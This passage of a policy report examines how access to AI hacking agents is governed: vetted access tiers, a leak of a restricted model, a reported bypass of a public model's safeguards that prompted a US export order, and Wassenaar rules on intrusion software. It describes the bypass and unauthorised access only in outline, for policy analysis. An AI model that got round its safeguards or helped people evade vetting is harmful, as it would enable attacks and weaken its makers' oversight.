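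| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | Organisations, with up to 75 users | Proof of professional testing, stricter security, staff background checks |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and bank transfers | Organisations, with up to 25 users | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Finding flaws, reviewing code, responding to break-ins | Individuals and organisations | Identity or company review, and a hardware security key for individuals |
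| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Advanced vulnerability research and exploit testing | Individuals and organisations | Separate approval, with a further one for the newest specialised model |

The checks on individuals resemble those for opening a bank account. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check and a "know your customer" procedure. Organisations in Anthropic's middle tier need more, such as an industry accreditation or a redacted report of an earlier test. But the evidence for background checks and other internal controls is the applicant's own attestation.

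After approving users, Anthropic normally stores what they send to the model so that it can look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access at any time. It also bans some uses in every tier, including extortion and mass destruction of data. Security firms need separate approval before using the model on their clients' systems.

Access tiers can differ greatly in the capabilities they provide. OpenAI tested its August models on a private set of advanced requests, such as linking several exploits together. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol model completed 1.5 per cent of them. Under Daybreak Blue, which removes external filters but keeps the model's trained refusals, it completed 2.0 per cent. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialised model available under Daybreak Red, completed 95.0 per cent. By this measure, almost all of the sensitive capability was in the Red tier, so wrongly admitting someone to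 it would matter far more than wrongly admitting them to Blue.

Anthropic's restriction now works differently from the original Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so vetting determines who may use it with fewer safeguards. Anyone who found a reliable way around Fable's safeguards would gain much of what the vetting is meant to protect.

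In early December, Anthropic aimed to decide applications for its lowest tier within two days. Reviews for Red Team Access were taking longer than the intended two weeks because of high demand. Companies could also apply to build products on the model, as long as their customers could not direct it or see its raw output.

### Where vetting has failed

Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. According to Bloomberg's account, summarised in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), one member of a private chat group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where the company kept the model, partly from information in an earlier leak. Anthropic said it had no evidence of access beyond the contractor's systems, The Next Web reports.

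The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but it still had access when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April, about two weeks after the launch. That is a poor result for a programme that relies on monitoring. David Lindner, head of security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also claimed that China must already have got in, but this was a guess.

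Anthropic's current limits of 75 and 25 users per organisation reduce the number of people who could leak access. Hardware keys make accounts harder to steal. Neither measure stops an approved user from misusing the model, so the companies still need to monitor its use.

Supporters of vetting can fairly reply that the group gained access to a model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not get a copy of it. Anthropic could cut off that access once it found out, which it could not have done if the group had stolen the weights.

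Vetting can also shut out the people it is meant to serve. OpenAI found a fault in its checks for Daybreak Blue, removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners to reapply. It apologised but did not promise to restore access. Approved users may still not get a useful tool. OpenAI's earlier specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed only 57.3 per cent of the advanced requests, and security researchers complained about its refusals.

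### Who gets left out

Axios describes selective access as a new centre of power, because AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools. Glasswing's selection rule favoured large organisations, since few small ones maintain software whose failure could affect 100 million people. In June, Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such capabilities, but the programme had only about 200 members.

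The current programmes are much more open, but their higher tiers are harder to get into. An independent penetration tester, however experienced, can get only Anthropic's lowest tier. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can qualify for the middle tier if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can document recent work. An established firm can reasonably meet these conditions, but a new one cannot.

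Access also depends on location. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region, and its support staff cannot make exceptions. In the October version of Anthropic's programme page, the possible grounds for refusal included an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access. There are good security reasons for these restrictions, but they mean that a hospital's security team can be denied access because of its government, and that an electricity company outside the United States needs a review involving the US government to get the top tier.

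Anthropic also has a commercial interest in these decisions. It sells Claude Security, and it decides which other security companies may build products on its restricted models. A competitor whose application takes months will lose customers even if nobody acts in bad faith.

The best reply to the fairness objection is that defenders can benefit without access. When a Glasswing partner repairs a flaw in a common operating system, a clinic that installs the update is safer even if it has never heard of the programme. Anthropic has also promised $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The credits are for Anthropic's own models, but they address a real shortage.

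However, shared repairs help only with shared software. They don't fix a default password on a clinic's own database or a mistake in a town council's website. Somebody has to test the particular network to find those problems, and a free framework such as ARTEMIS helps small organisations more than a list of privileged partners does, if they have the staff to use it.

### Checking results without the full record

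Other researchers cannot properly check a result if the evidence is private. Dhakal and colleagues recommend that future papers publish enough logs for readers to study why agents failed, but the two logs they published cover a tiny share of their 1,456 attempts. They acknowledge that the models may have already known the public test problems, and the full logs might help readers tell whether an agent worked out an answer or remembered it. They also concede that the released data cannot show every outside address the agents tried to contact, information readers would want after the Hugging Face break-in.

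The defence for withholding the logs is that anyone can rerun the released test. One pass through all 104 tasks with GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, cost about $70. Most university groups could afford that to check the main finding, but so could an attacker who wanted to produce a similar set of logs, so withholding them protects less than it first appears to.

The companies' figures are harder to check. OpenAI's completion rates come from an internal test, and outsiders would need both the questions and the restricted model to repeat it. Letting a trusted third party check the figures would partly solve this. OpenAI gave an earlier specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute so they could test its abilities and safeguards. Research teams could likewise show withheld logs to referees or another laboratory in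 confidence.

### Who could vet university releases

A university team has no department for checking identities. A doctoral student who receives a request for a hacking agent can look up the sender's publications and perhaps ask a supervisor, but this check is weak and favours people with well-known employers.

Most universities already have an ethics board that could review releases, but its main job is to protect people who take part in studies, and an agent that attacks practice machines has no human participants. Under US federal rules, these boards also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying new knowledge among a study's risks, which would seem to exclude most later misuse of published code. A university could set up a separate committee for dual-use security research, as some do for work on dangerous pathogens. It would need members who understand hacking agents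 and are willing to tell a colleague not to publish.

Conferences have the expertise and more leverage, since researchers need to get their papers accepted. A programme committee could require authors to explain what they are withholding, and could inspect it privately. USENIX Security, one of the main conferences in the field, already asks authors to discuss ethics and expects them to share their code and data unless they justify keeping something back. But committee review can come too late. Zhuo and colleagues circulated their paper as a preprint, and a team can put its code online the same way, months before any committee sees the work. Funders could step in earlier by making a release plan a condition of the grant.

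For the strongest trained agents, a public institute could keep the files and run them for approved researchers, who would submit a test and receive the scores. This would come close to the audited range that Zhuo and colleagues want, and each university would not have to pay to build its own. The arrangement makes little sense for a framework as small as Cochise, because a competent programmer could probably write a replacement in less time than the institute would take to process an application.

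## The case for export control

An export control requires a seller to get the government's permission, called a licence, before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge to a foreign country or person. States control weapons this way, as well as "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use system under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Supporters of controlling AI hacking agents want officials, rather than companies or university committees, to decide which foreigners may have the most capable ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models for 18 days.

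### Why supporters want the state to decide

The first reason supporters of export control give is national security. An agent that can break into a country's power grid or ministries is useful to an enemy's armed forces, whatever its makers intended. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites a 2024 assessment by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that AI models could support powerful offensive cyber operations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that China-linked groups used Anthropic's Claude against foreign governments and critical infrastructure in 2025.

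Governments also know things about foreign customers that companies don't. A company can check an applicant's passport and business registration, but a front company for an intelligence service will have both. BIS has seen this with AI chips, which Chinese firms bought through subsidiaries in countries the restrictions didn't cover. An official with access to intelligence reports has some chance of recognising such a buyer. Anthropic seems to accept part of this argument, since it reviews applicants for its highest access tier together with the US government.

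Under a licence requirement, officials can still approve a sale, attach security conditions, or exempt whole groups of buyers. The 2025 BIS rule let most companies from 18 low-risk places, including Japan and Denmark, buy advanced chips without a licence if they met certain conditions.

The last reason for export control is that countries can adopt a common rule, which would remove each government's incentive to be laxer than the others. If one country requires licences for hacking agents and its neighbour does not, a seller can move next door, and the first country loses the business without becoming safer. France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process to curb the misuse of commercial hacking tools. In *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber Intrusion Capabilities*, Bromley and Brockmann (2026) advise governments that support the process's code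 of practice. They discuss sharing and publishing licence decisions, which would make it harder for a seller refused in one country to try another. They also warn that such controls are complicated to set up and enforce.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

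The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes his claim that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", but Anthropic described it as narrow and minor. Officials may also have feared that a China-linked group would use the bypass, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* treats this as unconfirmed because it rests on anonymous sources.

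At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in that time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

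Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, argued that a narrow bypass should not force the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said the technique had found a few simple, known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write equivalent code.

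Publishers of open hacking tools also argue that their tools add little to what attackers already have. They usually cite earlier releases, while Anthropic ran a direct comparison. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison covered only what was in Amazon's report, so it could not show what a more persistent attacker might have got out of Fable.

This uncertainty is the best argument for the government's speed. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the order as the cautious choice, in which officials stop the export first and settle the technical dispute later. But the order also hurt defenders. It covered Mythos as well, so Glasswing partners lost access even though the reported bypass concerned Fable.

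### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that he lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned to customers the next day.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says the classifier stops the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and that government researchers who tested the old and new safeguards found both extremely strong. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models for testing, report serious bypasses quickly, and supply staff and computing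 power for joint research. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it also began drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft scale rates a bypass by how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it.

Supporters of export control can fairly count these changes as results, though the government may not have needed an export order to get them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to vetted partners after officials merely asked. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so the request may have carried an implied threat.

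No court ruled on whether the order was legal. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable and had employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. The company asked a federal judge to cancel the order and called the harm to its business "existential", The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports. It argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Legion dropped the case once access returned, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports.

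### Whether using a model is an export

The order took the form of an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that BIS has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but no earlier letter had applied as widely as this one.

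According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation covering items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the second ground some factual basis, but finds no precedent for applying it to every foreigner in the world.

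The order was also new in treating the model itself as a controlled item and its use over the internet as an export. If an engineer in Toronto types a question into Fable, the model's weights stay on a server in the United States and only the answer crosses the border. In published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had told companies that such remote use was not an export as long as they transferred no underlying technology or source code.

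If the Canadian engineer works in San Francisco, nothing crosses a border, so the government has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a question does not release the model, because the user never sees its weights, design or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release.

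The government could object that someone who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them, a practice called distillation, but the essay concludes that this possibility shouldn't turn ordinary use into a release. The deemed export rule similarly leaves out object code, the form of a program that machines run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

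Rozenshtein finds the government's position more plausible. Export law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, so some of a model's answers might qualify. This theory suits hacking agents better than general chatbots, since a working exploit delivered to a foreign customer looks much more like a traditional export than tax advice does. But by itself, the theory would support controls only on particular answers. Rozenshtein argues that the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters did not work to justify blocking all foreign use.

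Congress may settle the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department require a licence when a foreign person uses a controlled item over a network and the use could pose a serious risk to national security. The Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reproduces the debate, in which Representative Bill Huizenga argued that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". Another supporter, Michael Baumgartner, cited access to tools for offensive cyber operations as an example of what the bill should stop. The text does not name such tools, and it covers only items already within the export control system. The bill was still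 pending at the end of June, and Mayer Brown takes its existence as a sign that the department did not yet have the power it had just used.

### The rule that exempted open weights

The Biden administration had made nearly the opposite choices in its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, shortly before it left office. The rule required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most advanced systems. It exempted open weights and placed no new limits on using a model over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that anyone who stole the weights could copy them anywhere at once, while users abroad could benefit from a model without holding a copy.

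The rule therefore would not have restricted the kind of access that the June order stopped. It also might have required a company to get a licence to store its secret weights on a foreign server, even though it exempted companies that published theirs. Reddie's practical reason for the exemption is that nobody can contain weights after publication. But the rule then put the strictest requirements on developers who could still limit the damage.

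The Trump administration announced in May 2025, before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule, which it said would have stifled innovation. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed it in November 2026. The repeal also removed the control-list entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule restricts data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Its stated reasons include cyber-espionage, but the rule controls chips, not the agents that run on them.

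### Applying export control to hacking agents

The government's June order took effect within hours because Anthropic ran both models on servers it could control. If the makers of ARTEMIS or Cochise had received the same order, they could have removed their own download pages but not the copies on other people's machines. American export rules also generally exclude published software.

Controls on a hosted model indirectly affect published frameworks. When Anthropic disabled Fable, any framework that relied on it stopped working until its user chose another model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to check for internal tools and autonomous agents that might call the models unnoticed. But changing models is often easy. Cochise can use a model that runs on the user's own computer, and no export order can switch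 that model off.

Licensing is most practical for a company that hosts a complete hacking agent and knows its customers. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objects that online AI services do not ask for nationality, that users can disguise their location, and that an American can forward the answers to a foreigner. Checking identity documents, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do for their restricted models, reduces the first two problems but does not stop an American from forwarding answers.

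Officials would also have to define what needs a licence. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could identify the dangerous technical features and publish them in a temporary control category, so that every developer knows the threshold. Training compute would be a poor measure for hacking agents. Training takes very roughly six operations per parameter per example, so a small attack policy with 20,000 parameters trained on 100 million examples would need about 10¹³ operations, or one ten-trillionth of the Diffusion Rule's threshold. A framework such as Cochise has no training of its own, so its training compute would be zero.

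SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* explains that governments can control an item based on its buyer or intended use, even if it is not on a control list. Governments then don't have to set a technical threshold, and the approach suits cases where a foreign intelligence service orders an agent from a vendor. It works less well when a buyer claims to be testing its own network, because the same agent can attack other networks.

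The government can also abuse such wide discretion. In February, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company sought limits on their use for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon later declared the company a supply-chain risk. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable hacking abilities, which made it hard to tell whether the order was motivated by security or a grudge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, provided the law guarded against favouritism. A public standard and a right of appeal would protect small developers of hacking agents even more than Anthropic, since few of them could spend weeks lobbying in Washington.

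The June case is also weak evidence about how a rule shared by many countries would work, because the United States acted alone and its allies were among those cut off. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, found it absurd to favour selling advanced chips to China while barring the British from America's best models. The order also did not cover Kimi K2.7, a Chinese company's model that could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report.

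## What the Wassenaar rules on intrusion software did and what they reach

Many countries already had export rules for hacking tools before the June order against Anthropic. These rules come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on common lists of weapons and dual-use goods and control them under their own laws. The group added hacking tools in 2013 to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments, but the wording also covered much ordinary security research. The United States took until 2022 to get the wording changed and settle its own version. Under the current American rules, a company may need a licence to sell an attack tool privately to one foreign customer, but it can post the same tool online for everyone without one.

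### Spyware and the Arab Spring

After the Arab revolutions of 2011, the archives of fallen governments showed that Western companies had sold them equipment for censorship and surveillance. According to *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018), human rights groups sued a French company over equipment for the Libyan government that activists said had enabled torture. In Britain, Privacy International and other groups pressed the government to restrict sales of software that let regimes intercept e-mails and webcam images. Critics singled out France and Britain for allowing such exports, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Both governments then proposed additions to the Wassenaar lists, and all 41 members agreed to them in December 2013.

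One addition covered equipment that searches the internet traffic of a whole country or region. The other covered systems that work with "intrusion software", and this is the one that could apply to hacking agents.

Each member decides how to enforce the lists. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) notes that no member can veto another's sale, whereas members of the arrangement's Cold War predecessor could. China and Israel are not members, although Israeli law adopts the lists automatically. Russia is a member and can block changes to the lists, because every change needs consensus.

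### The definition of intrusion software

*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, the US draft rule published in the Federal Register in May 2015, gives the full definition of intrusion software. The definition has two parts, and software must meet both.

Under the first part, the software's makers must have designed or modified it either (A) to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs and firewalls, or (B) to defeat "protective countermeasures". These countermeasures are techniques for running code safely, such as sandboxing, which confines a program so that it cannot affect the rest of the device.

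The second part requires the software to extract data or modify system or user data (C), or to change the normal path of a running program so that the program carries out instructions from outside (D). The whole definition is therefore (A or B) and (C or D).

Spyware that hides from antivirus programs and copies messages is intrusion software because it avoids detection and extracts data. An exploit that breaks out of a browser's sandbox and runs the attacker's code also qualifies, because it defeats a technical protection and makes a program run outside instructions. A scanner that only lists a network's flaws falls outside the definition because it doesn't extract or alter data or make a program run outside instructions. A script that logs in with a default password and copies a database probably falls outside it too, because it extracts data without hiding or defeating a technical protection.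 An AI agent that only tried known passwords could do a lot of damage and still not be intrusion software.

The definition also explicitly excludes debuggers, reverse-engineering tools, copy-protection software, and programs that owners install to track or recover their devices.

### Why the exploit itself is not controlled

The negotiators listed for control the systems, equipment and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, but not intrusion software itself, which they only defined. They also listed the "technology" (in export law, technical information) for developing intrusion software.

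This choice fits the way spyware companies work. Hinck gives the example of the Italian firm Hacking Team, which sold surveillance toolkits to governments. Besides an exploit, a police force that buys such a toolkit needs a way to deliver the spyware to a suspect's phone, give it instructions and retrieve the data it collects. The list covers these other parts.

Controlling the intrusion software itself would have had some absurd results. An antivirus researcher would have needed a licence to send a malware sample to a colleague abroad, and a traveller with an infected phone would arguably have exported spyware each time they crossed a border.

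But under the compromise, a researcher can send a finished exploit abroad, while unpublished information on how to develop it may be controlled technology. Bratus (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, objected that researchers learn little from an exploit alone, and that they need to tell each other why an attack succeeds and how to find others like it before they can defend against a whole class of attacks.

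### The American draft of May 2015

BIS, the American export control agency, published its draft on 20 May 2015. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada, with almost no exceptions. BIS would normally have refused a licence for any item with zero-day exploit or "rootkit" capabilities (a rootkit hides an intruder's presence on a machine). Applicants would also have had to hand over the source code behind the controlled functions on request.

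Bratus showed that this would have covered a lot of ordinary work. Analysts run malicious code in a sealed test environment and exchange signals with it to see what it does, so their software is specially designed to "communicate with" intrusion software. Teachers and contest organisers write deliberately flawed programs for students to break into. A successful solution defeats a protection and delivers instructions, so it is intrusion software, and the exercise communicates with it. These exercises are the closest the dispute came to today's training environments, where AI agents attempt similar tasks.

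Even a harmless demonstration could qualify as intrusion software. Researchers often prove that a Windows program has a flaw by making it open the calculator. This takes the program off its normal path and makes it carry out outside instructions. Cisco had recently released an exploit against a piece of ransomware so that victims could recover their files, and Bratus argued that this too met every part of the definition.

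BIS said it knew of no defensive products that the draft would cover, apart from penetration testing products. Besides the test environments, Bratus named tools that write exploits automatically to prove that a flaw is real. Start-ups often shared such tools with universities only under confidentiality agreements, so publishing the tools to avoid the licence requirement was not an option. Bratus also supervised foreign graduate students. Under the deemed export rule, explaining unpublished attack methods to them in New Hampshire could have counted as an export to their home countries.

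Security companies, including Symantec and FireEye, complained about the Wassenaar definition as well as the American draft. They argued that the definition covered legitimate security products that hook into a computer's system and modify its code.

Some human rights groups that had supported the controls also objected to the draft. In *Comments to the U.S. Department of Commerce*, Anderson (2015), a computer scientist, and five organisations, including Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, wanted controls on spyware and cited leaked documents showing that Hacking Team had customers in Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Sudan. But they thought BIS should concentrate on the buyers, because spyware companies sell expensive products discreetly to a few governments, while testing tools go to thousands of private users.

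Anderson and the groups therefore asked BIS to exempt mass-market security software, broadly permit penetration testing tools that go to non-government users, and control exploit-writing technology only when it goes to governments or serves military or police purposes. They also asked BIS to clarify "generation" of intrusion software so that the term would not cover ordinary development tools.

### How the wording changed

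BIS received almost 300 comments and withdrew the draft. According to Hinck, a House oversight committee also sharply criticised the Commerce Department. In March 2016 Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker said the United States would try to remove the intrusion software controls from the Wassenaar lists altogether. That December, the other members did not agree even to narrower language. They may have had less reason to reopen the text because the European Union had already added the controls to its own list in 2015.

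Members of Congress from both parties urged the new Trump administration to try again, and in December 2017 the Wassenaar members accepted three changes.

- The controls on systems and software now cover those designed for the generation, "command and control", or delivery of intrusion software. The earlier text covered "operation" of it and "communication with" it.
- The controls on technology no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response.
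- The software control no longer covers products that only install updates with the permission of the system's owner.

The first change removed the phrase that had covered malware test environments and deliberately flawed teaching software. But the word "generation" stayed, so a tool specially designed to write exploits automatically may still be controlled. This affected a small research field in 2017, but it could now affect any unpublished AI agent built to find a flaw and write the exploit on its own.

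The second change let researchers report flaws across borders. Vulnerability disclosure means identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, in order to get it fixed. Incident response means exchanging necessary information about an attack with the people dealing with it. A researcher in Boston can therefore send a German software company an unpublished exploit and a full explanation of how it works, without having to publish either afterwards.

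The exemption depends on the recipient's role. It does not apply if the same researcher sends the explanation to a German professor who studies attack methods but has no part in fixing the flaw. If both intend to publish their work, a separate exclusion for fundamental research may cover them. When BIS invited comments on its new rules in late 2021, some respondents complained about the exemption's limit because researchers often share information that is not about repairing one particular flaw. BIS refused to widen the definitions in its final version of May 2022 (Federal Register, 2022). It replied that much of what the respondents had in mind, such as describing attackers' tactics or identifying a flawed product, was not controlled anyway.

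The new American rules took almost four years to appear. BIS published them in October 2021, they took effect in March 2022, and BIS revised them that May. BIS received 12 comments this time.

### Who needs a licence now

The American rules still require a licence for the listed items, but License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports) removes the requirement for most customers. The table follows the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.22 Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)* and leaves out some narrow exceptions.

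| Recipient of a listed software tool | Ordinary sale | To fix a flaw or respond to an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone in an embargoed country, such as Iran | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A government body in a country of concern | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A private firm in China, Russia or another high-concern country | Licence needed | No licence |
| A bank, insurer, medical provider or American subsidiary in the same high-concern countries | No licence | No licence |
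| A private firm elsewhere | No licence | No licence |
| A government body in a country that is not of concern | No licence | No licence |

Countries of concern include some American partners, such as Israel and Taiwan, though their national incident response teams can receive tools for certain purposes. The term "government" also includes state research institutes, people acting on a government's behalf, and utilities in which a government owns at least 25 per cent of the voting shares. A private bank and a state-owned electricity company in Shanghai would therefore face different rules for the same testing tool.

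The exception does not apply, whoever the buyer is, if the seller knows or has reason to know that the buyer will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

ACE treats most private buyers leniently and concentrates its restrictions on governments, which is much of what the human rights groups had asked for in 2015. It also largely solved the problem Bratus described for foreign students. Most can work on listed tools in an American laboratory without a licence, but nationals of embargoed countries and students acting for the government of a country of concern cannot.

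Many commercial testing tools fall under older encryption rules instead, because they encrypt their traffic or crack passwords. A seller could therefore have added encryption to a tool and used the more generous encryption exception. In 2022 BIS closed this possible loophole by adding the same limit on unauthorised use to that exception.

### Why posting a tool online is different

The licence rules apply only to items that are "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the main US rules on dual-use exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* state that publicly available software and technology "are not subject to the EAR". An openly released hacking agent therefore usually falls outside the licence rules, whether or not it generates intrusion software.

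The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.7 Published* defines publication as making something available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website is enough. Sending a manuscript or dataset to a conference or a foreign co-author also counts if the sender intends it to become public once accepted.

The result looks perverse. An American company needs a licence to sell an attack tool to a Chinese intelligence agency, and it would be very unlikely to get one. But the company would not break this rule by posting the tool on a public website, where the agency could download it for free.

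One reason for the exclusion is that a government cannot recall copies people have already made, which is also true of open model weights. Another is that research depends on scientists being able to publish without asking officials first.

The third reason is freedom of speech. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software. MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which had constitutional protection as printed speech. According to inno3's *Open and controlled* (2026), *Bernstein* (1999) and *Junger* (2000) then led courts to treat encryption source code as speech under the First Amendment. The Harvard Law Review essay on the Fable order interprets the published-software exclusion as a way of writing First Amendment values into export law.

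These cases did not decide how far the protection goes. The appeals court withdrew its *Bernstein* opinion to rehear the case, and the *Junger* court said that what a program can do matters when judges weigh the government's security interests. The speech argument is probably strongest for a short, readable framework such as Cochise. It is weaker for a trained policy, because a person can understand very little from reading a file of learned numbers.

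The exclusion also made sense for spyware. Anderson and the groups noted that spyware depends on secrecy to keep working against security measures. A company that published its product would give antivirus companies a chance to detect it and would have little left to sell. This reasoning is weaker for hacking agents, because defenders can learn to recognise a published framework but cannot patch an agent's general ability to find new flaws.

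BIS has already limited the exclusion in two areas. It still controls the export of published files that a 3D printer or milling machine can use directly to make a gun or a gun's frame. It also controls some published encryption software unless the source code meets further conditions, which can include notifying BIS. BIS could try to write a similar limit for ready-to-run hacking agents, but it would have to define them, defend the rule against a free speech challenge, and accept that it could not remove existing copies.

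For now, the exclusion puts laboratories that restrict access at a disadvantage. A laboratory that gives its agent only to vetted users has not published it, so it may have to classify the agent and check every foreign recipient. Releasing everything openly avoids most of this work. A small research team without an export lawyer might choose open release for that reason alone, even if it thinks vetted access would be safer.

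### The European position

The European Union also exempts software "in the public domain" from export controls, which in export law means software the public can freely obtain, whatever its copyright status. According to inno3, the EU criteria resemble the American ones and require that there be no restrictions on use. Software licensed only for defensive research might therefore not qualify, even if anyone can download it.

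The EU's 2021 regulation also has two "catch-all" clauses that let governments control unlisted items. Article 4 covers military uses. Article 5 covers cyber-surveillance items intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law, as Chatham House explains. The public domain exclusion is in the notes to the EU's control list, so it is less clear whether it protects published software from these clauses. In practice, officials would find it hard to show that a publicly posted tool was intended for a particular government's abuses.

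Chinese law has no equivalent exclusion for open-source software. A Chinese laboratory that posts a hacking agent may therefore need to consider export rules that an American laboratory can ignore.

### Five items under the American rules

Suppose an American university laboratory wants to send some of its work to a private security company in China. The company is not on any blacklist, does no work for the government and is not trying to fix a particular flaw. The laboratory would ask four questions to find out whether it needs a licence.

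1. Has it published the item? If so, the rules generally do not apply.
2. Is it exporting the item? Sending it abroad counts, and so does giving source code or controlled technology to most foreigners in the United States.
3. Is the item on the control list?
4. If so, does an exemption for disclosure or incident response apply, or License Exception ACE?

The answer to the second question is yes for everything the laboratory sends privately. It would be no if staff ran a tool for the client from an American server, because BIS's guidance does not treat that as an export. Letting the client operate the tool remotely has been more contentious since the June order.

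| Item | Published? | On the control list? | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished exploit | No | No | Usually not |
| Command tool | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same command tool, posted online | Yes | Does not matter | No |
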